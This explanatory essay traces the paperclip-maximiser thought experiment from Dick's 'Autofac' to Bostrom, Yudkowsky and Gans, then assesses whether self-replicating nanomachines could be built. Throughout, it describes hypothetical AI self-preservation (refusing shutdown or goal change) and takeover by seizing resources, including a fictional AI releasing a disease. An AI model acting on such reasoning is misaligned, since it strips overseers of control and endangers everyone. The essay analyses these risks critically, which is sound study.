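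### The stopping rule in "Autofac"

The automatic factories in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) have a rule for stopping, but nobody can satisfy it. In the story, which Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* reproduces, a machine sent by the local factory tells the survivors that the network will shut down only when its output "merely duplicates outside production". There is no outside production because the network controls all the equipment. When the survivors say they would rather go without milk until they can find cows, the machine replies that there are no cows and that its original instructions describe milk as essential to the human diet.

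Both rules would have been sensible in wartime. People needed factories that kept working when communications failed, and a factory that withdrew once private industry had recovered would do no harm. The designers overlooked that the network could prevent that recovery by holding the machines and raw materials other producers needed.

The survivors eventually provoke a war between the factories by piling up tungsten, which the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories have both run short of, where both send search parties. The factories fight over the heap, line up allies, and suspend all deliveries of consumer goods, so they no longer serve anyone even though they are still following their orders to collect raw material.

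More than a year later, the survivors cut their way into the ruined Kansas City factory and find a sealed level still running and shooting pellets into the sky. The pellets contain machinery too small to analyse without a microscope. In one pellet that landed some time ago, the machinery is building a miniature copy of the factory. Freitas and Merkle remark that a modern reader might take these "metal seeds" for self-replicating nanorobots. On that reading, Dick had linked an order to produce with something like grey goo three decades before Drexler's book.

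In a 1976 note reprinted by Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick explained that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might develop a survival instinct like that of living things. Later versions of the idea do not need an instinct. A factory that is switched off produces nothing, so a capable enough agent with a production goal has a reason to keep itself running.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known later version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom considered a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought it perfectly possible for such an intellect to have a single, arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. This could happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. The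 superintelligence would then turn first the Earth and later growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, also has a claim to the example. He mentioned a machine intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany. Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, so the dates do not show who thought of the example first. In the paper, Bostrom cites two other works by Yudkowsky but credits nobody with the paperclips. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered writing.

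The websites where people discuss the example most have credited different people with it. An older version of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom with the first description, while the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky with the first mention. The two men knew each other's work, so one may have borrowed the example from the other in conversation, or both may have thought of it separately.

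A later version of the LessWrong entry, which Yudkowsky helped to edit, gives an exact definition. The agent always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility, the score by which it ranks outcomes, is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts:

U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

where t₁ is the lifetime of the first paperclip, t₂ that of the second, and so on. Ten paperclips that last an hour score the same as one that lasts ten hours. People, forests and the agent itself do not appear in the formula.

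### From the goal to the replicators

The argument that such an agent would build self-replicators has four premises about the agent and its situation, an intermediate conclusion, and one further premise about the best way to proceed:

1. Every additional unit adds value, however many already exist. (goal)
2. Making units takes matter and energy, and the agent can use almost any kind. (ability)
3. Nothing else has value, except as a means to more units. (goal)
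4. The agent is capable enough to get the matter and energy, even if people object. (ability)
5. The agent will therefore convert everything it can reach. (conclusion)
6. Machines that copy themselves are the fastest means of doing this. (ability)
7. The agent will therefore build them. (conclusion)

The premises about the goal rest on what Yudkowsky and others call the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. In reply to the common objection that a truly intelligent agent would see that paperclips are pointless, Bostrom argued that an agent judges every option by the goal it has at the time. Just as a true friend would refuse to become someone who wanted to hurt you, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to change its goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

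The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*. He wrote that people who fear AI takeovers are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. His second point is very close to the orthogonality thesis. The argument above does not depend on a desire to dominate, because the agent acquires resources only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky and others use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as energy, materials and their own survival. Pinker's objection does count against anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine would be greedy whatever its goal.

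A machine told to maximise output would treat people as expendable if it valued nothing else. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky wrote that, for a paperclip maximiser, leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips". If the machine gave even a modest value to living things, the loss from destroying them might exceed the gain. Orthogonality shows that a goal without such a value is possible, but not how likely anyone is to produce one.

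A human body contains roughly four grams of iron, enough for about four small steel paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser limited to present methods would gain very little from using people as material. To gain more, it would need ways to make paperclips from other elements or to turn those elements into iron. Even then, living matter would add little, since the carbon in all living things amounts to about a ten-billionth of the Earth's mass. An agent able to use the whole planet would destroy the biosphere mainly because it was in the way, whereas grey goo would consume living matter as its raw material.

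How capable the AI must be depends on the world around it. Most versions of the scenario assume an intelligence explosion, in which an AI uses each improvement to itself to make the next and soon far surpasses people. The Alignment Forum entry adds that such an explosion may not be necessary. If machines already ran most of society, an AI of fairly modest general intelligence might take control of them by some narrow trick.

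### Why copying might be the fastest means

The argument that self-copying machines are the quickest route to unlimited output predates the paperclip thought experiment. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", solar-powered machines that would sit on the seashore and build copies of themselves from materials in the air, water and sand. People would harvest them for a material such as magnesium, as they harvest cotton. According to Freitas and Merkle, this was the first suggestion of a practical use for self-replicating machines.

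Moore admitted that an automatic factory would be simpler than his plants, but it would make goods at a constant rate, while the plants would multiply, perhaps doubling every year. He added that people could not let them reproduce indefinitely, because they would soon fill the oceans and continents, and he suggested building in a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them.

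Moore's plants are free-living replicators with a legitimate commercial purpose, so they are an exception to the claim that manufacturers would have no use for such machines. But he compared them with a factory that never grows, not one that builds more factories. His argument therefore supports copying in general, but it supports copying outdoors only where free materials are worth more than the extra equipment needed to gather them.

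An output maximiser would reach that point when the convenient feedstock ran out. Under Hall's stopping rule, an agent with an unlimited order would keep adding capacity until it met some physical limit. To raise that limit, it would need machines that could use seawater, rock or wood. These could be large mining and refining plants instead of microscopic replicators, and either might destroy the living world. The maximiser's goal therefore gives it a reason to consume the biosphere, but not necessarily with anything resembling grey goo.

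Speed may matter less to the agent than the argument implies. Under LessWrong's definition, a paperclip that lasts a billion years scores a billion paperclip-years. Waiting a century to begin production would cost only

100 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0000001

or one ten-millionth of that score. The agent should accept the delay if it increased the final number of paperclips by more than one part in ten million. Such an agent would have a strong preference for reaching more matter and only a weak one for reaching it soon. Its main reason to hurry would be that people might stop it, which makes speed a question of power as much as production.

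Commenting on Moore's plan in 1972, Dyson suggested that people might strictly limit self-reproducing machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and leave corals and oysters to collect minerals from the sea more quietly. He thought a rich society could accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of a harmonious environment. A machine told to maximise output would have no reason to accept that loss.

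### Asking for a fixed number

An obvious fix is to ask for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible, so that additional paperclips no longer add value. Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that this fix could fail, because the agent could never be completely certain it had finished. The count might be wrong, or its memory of making the paperclips might be false.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) distinguishes two production goals. An agent that had to make at least a million items might keep making spares to be safe. An agent that had to make exactly a million could not make spares, but it might keep building computing equipment to check its count and eventually use up all resources.

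Arithmetic shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose an outcome scores 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The agent has made and counted its paperclips, and it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million. Suppose also that every further check halves the remaining doubt. After *n* checks the doubt is

0.000001 ÷ 2ⁿ

and one more check would raise the expected score by half of that amount. After 20 checks the gain from another is less than one part in a trillion. It is still greater than zero, and the agent has no other use for its resources, so it checks again.

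If the agent also values something that checking uses up, each check lowers its score. Suppose the loss is a billionth of the score per check. The ninth check reduces the doubt by about two billionths, so it is worth making. The tenth would reduce it by slightly less than one billionth, so the agent stops. The agent therefore checks endlessly only if it values nothing else, and placing even a very small value on what the checking would destroy can end it. But the loss has to include everything people care about. If the agent values steel and electricity but not the atmosphere, it will limit only its use of steel and electricity.

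A deadline also helps, because if the score depends only on whether a million paperclips exist at midnight, nothing the agent does afterwards can change it. The guide *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons, goals that take few resources to satisfy, and risk-averse preferences as possible ways to discourage vast investments in infrastructure. But an order to make a million paperclips "as soon as possible" sets no such deadline, because the agent could still gain by checking its work after making them.

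Another proposal came from a reader of the guide, who pointed out that people usually settle for an answer that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An agent could likewise stop once it was 95% confident of success. This removes the motive for endless checks, but it does not rule out drastic plans, because taking over a steel industry may also give 95% confidence. The agent would need another reason to choose the modest plan.

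Another reader proposed ordering a machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The reader argued that a machine unable to understand the second part of this order could not understand the first part either. Bostrom had answered a similar objection by saying that understanding is separate from motivation, so an AI might know exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had given it. His answer seemed natural when people expected programmers to write goals in code. It is less natural for systems that take instructions in ordinary language and understand both parts of the order. Only experiments can show how reliably these systems act on what they understand.

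### A goal people wrote, or one that training produced

The paperclip example has two readings. In the first, people specify the wrong goal and the agent pursues it faithfully, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. In the second, people train the system towards a sensible goal, but training leaves it with a different one that nobody intended, which is a failure of inner alignment. In this reading, the paperclips stand for whatever odd thing the system happens to value.

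According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky has said that he meant a failure of inner alignment. He explained in 2018 that he had imagined a superintelligence with a goal that looks random to people and is satisfied most efficiently, per gram of matter, by tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. The entry calls the agent a "squiggle maximiser" so that readers don't imagine a company making paperclips. Bostrom's 2003 paper, however, plainly attributes the failure to the programmers' mistake, so the more familiar reading is not simply a misunderstanding of an earlier text. The two accounts describe different ways for things to go wrong.

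A manufacturer could reduce the risk from a badly written goal by adding a limit, a deadline, a budget or a ban on damage outside the factory, and by testing the order on a weak system first. Better wording would not help if the goal arose in training, because the system never adopted the goal as written. The company's line of business would hardly matter either. A system trained to answer medical questions could in principle acquire a goal that called for unlimited matter, and a factory's system might not.

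The reading that blames training therefore makes the danger wider and ties it less closely to production. It also brings the product closer to grey goo in one respect, because molecular machinery is suited to making the molecular squiggles that such an agent might value, whereas a steel mill can make ordinary paperclips.

### Nanotechnology as a means to power

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that he expected the first superintelligence to develop any technology that people could already foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing. The superintelligence might also produce weapons able to disarm a nuclear power and self-reproducing interstellar probes. A paperclip maximiser could therefore acquire replicators even if no human had built one.

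Bostrom also thought a well-designed superintelligence could help prevent people from using advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face the risks of superintelligence as well, whereas developing superintelligence first might let them avoid the dangers of nanotechnology altogether. He concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care". This advice depends on the agent's goal, because a paperclip maximiser could make replicators with the same ability that a friendly superintelligence would use to stop them.

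Yudkowsky once regarded nanotechnology as a threat in its own right. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites his claim that it would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The failed forecast is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it doesn't show whether an output maximiser would try to build self-replicating nanomachines.

In Yudkowsky's later work, nanotechnology is mainly a way for an AI to gain power over the physical world. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI would very probably have goals that nobody chose, and that people would lose a conflict with it. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, considers technologies that an advanced AI "might realistically develop". In the book's illustrative story, an AI named Sable first weakens humanity with an engineered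 disease.

Nanotechnology is only one possible route in this argument. A chess player can predict that a much stronger program will win without predicting its moves, and Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about superintelligence. Critics who doubt that an AI could develop nanotechnology quickly may have a good case against that route, but the AI could take another, such as persuasion, hacking, disease or control of ordinary factories.

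The same flexibility makes the argument hard to test. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The charge of unfalsifiability has some force here, because no finding about a particular technology could refute the claim that some technology would suffice. The flexibility also means that the argument supports the grey goo scenario less than it first appears to. An AI with many ways to gain power could be very likely to use one of them and still be unlikely to choose free-living replicators.

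### Gans's objection

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepted that people might be unable to control a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but argued that the maximiser would face the same problem with any more powerful AI it created. He began with the "jungle" economy, a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which the strong take what the weak own. They devised it as a counterpart to the usual models of voluntary exchange.

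In Gans's version, people range in power from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and a person of power *s* owns resources f(s). The AI starts with no power. It can reach power *y* by spending c(y), and can then take everything that weaker people own. The amount left for making paperclips is

R(y) = ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral adds up the possessions of everybody below *y*. Gaining more power brings a net benefit as long as the next person's possessions are worth more than the extra cost of overpowering that person, that is, as long as f(y) > c′(y).

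To illustrate this condition, suppose everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1, so that f(s) = 1. If gaining power y uses y²/4 of the world's resources, each further unit of power uses y/2, which is never more than a half and so always less than the gain of 1. The AI therefore conquers everyone, uses a quarter of the world's resources to do so and keeps three quarters for paperclips. If gaining power uses y² instead, each further unit uses 2y, which equals the gain when y is a half. The AI stops there, having taken half the world's resources and used a quarter on power, which leaves a quarter for paperclips. Conquering everyone would leave it with nothing for paperclips, so the stronger half of humanity keeps its property even though the AI gives no value to people. An unlimited goal therefore leads to unlimited conquest only if gaining power uses few enough resources.

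Gans then assumed that an AI cannot buy power directly. Instead, it can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in power. This specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and spend all available resources on gaining still more power. The paperclip AI would foresee that it would end up with no paperclips, so it would never switch the specialist on. It could safely create research AIs to find better ways of making paperclips, since these would have no power to seize anything. Since the paperclip AI could not take resources by force, it would have to trade for them, and people would be no worse off.

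The paperclip AI might try giving the specialist a safer order to gather resources, hand them over and stop. Gans replied, using Bostrom's argument about fixed targets, that the specialist could never be sure it would not be needed again, so it would have a reason to stay switched on and keep accumulating power. If that argument shows that people cannot control a superintelligence with a limited order, a superintelligence has the same reason to doubt that such an order would control its specialist.

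Gans made an exception for an "integrated" AI, which could improve itself while keeping its original goal, without creating a separate successor. The first model applies to such an AI, and conquest may benefit it. He left open whether an AI could be like this. In a shorter version for the economics site VoxEU, he added a second exception for an AI that could solve the control problem with perfect confidence. He thought the greater risk was that a person would deliberately give an AI the goal of acquiring power.

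Perfect confidence is more than a paperclip maximiser would need. Suppose it could make 10¹² paperclips by peaceful trade, or 10²⁷ (about a sixth of the Earth's mass, at a gram each) if it created a power-seeking successor that stayed loyal. If the successor turned on it, there would be none. Let *p* be the chance of loyalty. An agent that ranks its options by the expected number of paperclips will take the gamble whenever

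p × 10²⁷ > 10¹²

that is, whenever *p* is greater than one in a thousand trillion. Gans's result holds because betrayal in his model is certain. Under LessWrong's definition the agent has no aversion to risk, so the slightest hope of a loyal successor could outweigh everything it already had. A more cautious agent, whose score rose more and more slowly as paperclips accumulated, might hold back as Gans predicted.

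The objection is also weaker for replicators than for successor AIs. A microscopic machine that digests wood and copies itself needs no plans or ambitions, so building one does not create a rival mind. An exact copy of the agent would not conflict with it either, provided that both counted every paperclip and not only their own. The agent would still have to worry that some copies would not be exact.

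### Rogue copies

Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discusses inexact copies, among other subjects, in his 2026 essay *Let's make paperclips!*. He suggests that a civilisation devoted to paperclips might be surprisingly rich, with science, space travel, cooperation and perhaps art, though humans might no longer exist. He then asks who would keep the machines to their purpose.

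Without a central authority, he argues, natural selection would take over. A machine that spent slightly more energy on copying itself and slightly less on paperclips would leave more descendants. Another might save material by making smaller paperclips. Over many generations, paperclip production could dwindle or disappear. The result would be closer to Drexler's grey goo than to the original goal, because selection would favour the machines that copied themselves most successfully.

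The agent might face the greatest danger when it switches its machines from copying to production. While every machine is copying at full speed, a rogue machine that only copies itself has no advantage. But if it ignores the order to stop copying and start making paperclips, its descendants keep doubling while the number of other machines stays constant. If a billion machines obeyed and one did not, the rogue's descendants, which could use the finished paperclips as raw material, would outnumber the others after 30 generations, or a little over eight hours at Drexler's rate of 1,000 seconds per generation.

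Arun expects machines under a central controller to behave more like the cells of a single body. Some would still go wrong, much as cells become cancerous. The controller would destroy many of these rogue machines but might tolerate others if they did too little damage to justify hunting them down. A small ecosystem of rogues could then survive inside the larger system. Arun compares this with the hypothesis that some viruses began as pieces of cellular genetic material that escaped and became able to replicate on their own.

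Arun offers an analogy with biology and gives no estimate of how often machines would miscopy themselves. Machines with encrypted instructions, as the Foresight Guidelines recommend, might hardly evolve. An output maximiser would have reason to use such encryption, and to make copying depend on a broadcast signal, because every rogue machine would mean fewer paperclips. It might therefore build machines that copy themselves only when told to, which would protect its paperclips but would not stop it from using the machines to consume a forest.

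## Whether such replicators could be built

An output maximiser could use free-living replicators only if such machines are physically possible. The best-known argument that they are not came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. His September 2001 article in *Scientific American* was about how soon the world would see the tiny robots that Drexler envisaged, and its subtitle ends with "The simple answer is never."

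### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley imagined an assembler as a robot arm whose fingers pick up single atoms and put them in place. His "fat fingers" objection was that the fingers would not all fit in such a small space. An atom that forms a bond also affects the atoms around it, so the machine would need a finger for each of these as well, and fingers made of atoms cannot be thin enough. His "sticky fingers" objection was that a finger would bond to the atom it carried and not release it. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

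Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents that letter and three more that the two men exchanged. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold a small reactive molecule, bring it to the right place on the product, and let an ordinary chemical reaction form the bond. The molecule's other atoms would stay in position because they are already bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins, both join molecules precisely without fingers.

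This reply answers the fat fingers objection, because a ribosome puts chosen parts in a chosen order without gripping every atom. The stickiness objection needs a further answer. A tool has to bond to its cargo, so it can release the cargo only if that bond breaks before the cargo's new bond does. A designer therefore has to find bonds of the right relative strength, which may be possible for some materials and not for others.

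Smalley then granted that a tool like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where a replicator would get its enzymes and how it would detect when one was damaged and needed replacing. He argued that enzymes work only in water and that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. In his view, a replicator that used enzymes would share the weaknesses of living things, while one that worked without water would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

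Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Their conveyors and positioning devices would control where molecules met, preventing most unwanted reactions. He expected such devices to perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the right reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

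Drexler's appeal to enzymes is weaker evidence than it seems, because enzymes work in water with soft materials, while his machines would have to work dry with hard ones. But Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water was too strong, since some work in organic solvents that contain almost no water. In a June 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim.

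Only experiments could settle the remaining doubt about the length of the list. Drexler had asked for an independent review, and a committee of the US National Academies produced one in 2006. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed that such systems might eventually reach.

A fairly short list might be enough for a nanofactory. Drexler told GiveWell that the technology did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and he expected nanofactories to use a few common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. A free-living replicator would need a longer list, because it has to make all its own parts and take apart whatever it feeds on.

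### Machines that have to work in warm water

The British physicist Richard Jones objected more to the engineering than to the chemistry. In *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World soon after the Royal Society's July 2004 report, he accepted that Drexler's machines would not break any laws of physics. But he thought Drexler's supporters underestimated how differently matter behaves at the nanoscale.

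One difference is that water seems much thicker to a small object. The Reynolds number compares an object's tendency to keep moving with the drag of the fluid around it:

Re = (density × speed × size) ÷ viscosity

The Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity in a fluid, is about a billion for a submarine 100 metres long moving through water at 10 metres a second. It is about one hundred-thousandth for a machine a thousandth of a millimetre long moving through water at ten times its own length each second. If the machine's motor stopped, it would coast for less than the width of an atom.

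Another difference is Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. The typical distance by which heat shakes a part out of position is

x = √(kT/s)

where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *s* is the stiffness of the part. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. A part a hundred times as stiff shakes by only 0.02 nanometres. This is why Drexler wanted to build with materials like diamond. Jones still expected the shaking to make it very difficult to achieve the close fit that gears and bearings need.

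Surfaces also attract each other strongly at this scale. Jones thought a nanoscale submarine would probably stick to the first surface it touched, and that moving parts might seize up.

Living things use the random motion at this scale to carry molecules around a cell, and sticky surfaces to help proteins fold and assemble. Jones concluded that people should stop worrying about grey goo, because evolution had adapted life so well to the nanoscale. To cause grey goo, engineers would have to create an artificial form of life better suited to the Earth than existing life. He called that unrealistic for the next 20 years and probably for much longer. Those 20 years ended in 2024, and nobody has created such a life form.

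His objection is more serious for a free-living replicator than for a nanofactory, which can keep its machinery dry, clean and sealed in a vacuum. A replicator could have a sealed interior too, but its outer surface would have to work in rain, soil or sap. It would also have to take in raw material without admitting anything that would stick to its machinery or react with it.

It is less certain that nobody could improve on evolution. Jones acknowledged that we do not know how many alternative forms of life arose and failed, and said only that he would be very surprised if people could do better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that many good designs are out of evolution's reach. Suppose an improvement requires five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one organism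 in 100,000 will have all five (0.1⁵), so natural selection has almost no chance to favour the combination. Evolution also cannot restart a design from scratch. A nerve between a giraffe's brain and throat runs down the neck and back up because the giraffe inherited the layout from fish.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the forces that keep proteins folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think evolution uses such weak material because small mutations can modify it usefully, whereas an engineer could choose something stronger. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the blogger bhauth replied that there are several kinds of strength, and that a large diamond resists impact less well than some protein materials. Weak bonds are also useful to a machine that has to take things apart and rebuild them.

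### What living cells prove

Microscopic factories that copy themselves using sunlight already exist, so free-living replication is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of algae, which can be a thousandth of a millimetre wide and double in number in less than a day.

Grey goo, however, requires a replicator that can outcompete these organisms. Their existence does not show that one could be harder, less selective about its food and faster to multiply, all at once. Cells make hard materials such as bone and wood, but their copying machinery stays soft and wet. Each species can digest only certain things, partly because mixed biomass is hard to process. The bacteria that double every 20 minutes do so on rich, ready-made nutrients, and organisms that build themselves from air, water and light are usually much slower. Some of these limits may be accidents of evolution, but others may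 be trade-offs that any replicator would face. A tough shell, for example, might make it harder to feed or divide.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as birds, at more than ten times the speed. This is good evidence that engineers can beat evolution at a task they choose. But aircraft cannot copy themselves, and neither can solar cells, which outperform leaves. Nobody has yet built a machine that beats living things at reproducing outdoors.

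### The attempt on diamond

Drexler proposed building such machines by mechanosynthesis, which builds a structure by mechanically moving reactive molecules into chosen positions. The main attempt to do this with diamond failed. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, recounts its history. The title uses Yudkowsky's phrase for hypothetical machines that would be as strong as diamond and multiply like bacteria.

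Freitas, Merkle and others formed the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They hoped to assemble complex structures on many devices in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all their publications were theoretical. One simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, which titotal compared to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away.

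In the simulation, the carbon bonded easily to the surface, but pulling it off again with the tool took less energy than leaving it behind. The best version of the tool failed in four out of five attempts. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools also tended to fuse if they touched, a serious problem for running many of them side by side.

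Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to try the experiment. He abandoned diamond after ten months because its surface was so hard to image that his team could not have told whether a transfer had worked. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch instead.

Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, an instrument that moves atoms with a fine tip. titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if they ever came, and described work on diamond mechanosynthesis as fairly dead. A LessWrong reader replied that at least two companies were pursuing it.

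### Carbon atoms on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since managed the step that the Nanofactory Collaboration could not, though on silicon instead of diamond. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote two papers that the company published in 2026. Researchers had been moving single atoms since around 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms. But according to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), which describes the method behind the new results, they had placed only a few elements and molecules with atomic precision.

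A scanning tunnelling microscope normally examines a surface with a sharp metal tip. In the inverted version, tall molecules on a surface replace the tip, and a flat silicon chip above them is the building site. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that each carried a pair of carbon atoms. They moved the chip towards a molecule until the carbon bonded to a prepared spot on the chip, then pulled the chip away with the carbon attached. They used no liquid and switched off the voltage during the transfer, so mechanical movement drove the reaction.

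The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The team also lengthened pairs into chains of four atoms. To make two such chains side by side took four transfers:

| Transfer | Successes | Success rate | Chance of getting this far without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| One pair lengthened to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
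| The other pair lengthened | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

Smalley had doubted that precise chemistry was possible with "only dry surfaces and a vacuum". These experiments achieved it, although he was right that a reaction depends on more than pushing molecules together. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The much higher rates in the table came from preparing the site first, so that the carbon had only one likely place to bond.

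Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They mainly replaced one germanium atom with carbon, which held the cargo more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, though a tool with a true success rate of about 98% could also do that. The team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. The designers could adjust the stickiness that Smalley had treated as a fatal flaw. The list of reliable reactions is still short but growing.

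All this is very far from a machine that copies itself. Drexler's assembler was to contain up to a billion atoms, which would take 500 million steps to place at two atoms a step. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the chance of a flawless result falls below half after 23 steps. An even chance of completing 500 million steps without a mistake would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 720 million. A practical design would tolerate some errors and correct others. Ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid roughly once in every few thousand, and cells cope by making many copies of each protein and destroying faulty ones. Blue and colleagues showed a simple form of correction when they removed stray silicon atoms from the surface.

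Speed is an equally large obstacle. Drexler assumed a rate of a million atoms a second. In the 2026 experiments, the microscope moved the chip closer in tiny steps and took a new image after each one. If each transfer took one minute (an illustrative figure), a single tool would need about 950 years to place a billion atoms.

The structures have no moving parts, whereas a self-replicator would have to build working mechanisms, including its own tools, power supply and controls. The microscope that made the structures is enormously larger than they are and cannot make any of its own parts, so it is not even an autoproductive system like the blacksmith's workshop. Chemists supplied its molecular tools, each of which delivered a single pair of carbon atoms. The carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), where heat shakes a part about a ninth as much as at room temperature.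 The silicon-removing tool worked at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) as well.

Chemists can already make nanoscale objects in great numbers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reviews DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes such as boxes, gears and rotors. A small batch yields around a trillion copies. But chemists have to supply the strands, and the resulting objects are less stiff than Drexler's designs. The review describes scaling up from the nanoscale as a huge barrier for atomically precise manufacturing as a whole.

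### Whether AI would shorten the path

Forecasts based on the current pace of research could be badly wrong if AI took over that research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that inventing advanced nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and that a superintelligence would not need to test for very long. They suggest it could start with ribosomes, which already build proteins from genetic instructions, and use those proteins to make better tools. This is their best guess, and they do not claim to know that early superhuman AI could do it.

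Their argument depends on how much of the work consists of thinking. If people would need *A* years of thinking and *B* years of experiments, and AI does the first *s* times as fast and the second *r* times as fast, the project takes

T = A/s + B/r

Suppose a project would take people 60 years, with 30 spent thinking and 30 running experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a human, which would reduce the thinking to about a day. If the experiments went no faster, the project would still take 30 years. To finish in one year, the AI would have to get through the experiments about 30 times as fast, for example by choosing them better or running many at once.

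titotal thought that experiments would be the bottleneck. A program learning to play Go can practise a hundred thousand games a minute, but laboratories have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. Simulation cannot replace this work entirely, because the equations of quantum chemistry are too hard to solve exactly for anything but very small systems.

The 2026 results give some support to both sides. Blue and colleagues calculated that the two bonds competing for the carbon were almost equally strong. This made it hard to predict which would break, so they had to measure how often each outcome occurred. But their calculations also suggested that a carbon atom in place of germanium would make the tool hold on, and the experiments confirmed this. An AI that made such predictions well would need fewer trials.

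In 2023, titotal mainly used AI to speed up coding and help write applications, which is a poor guide to what later models can do. Moriarty had suggested that machine learning could classify microscope images, improve the microscope's tip and position atoms. Blue and colleagues mention image classification as a way to identify the state of a molecular tool. That would remove some routine work, but a laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments would have to do much more.

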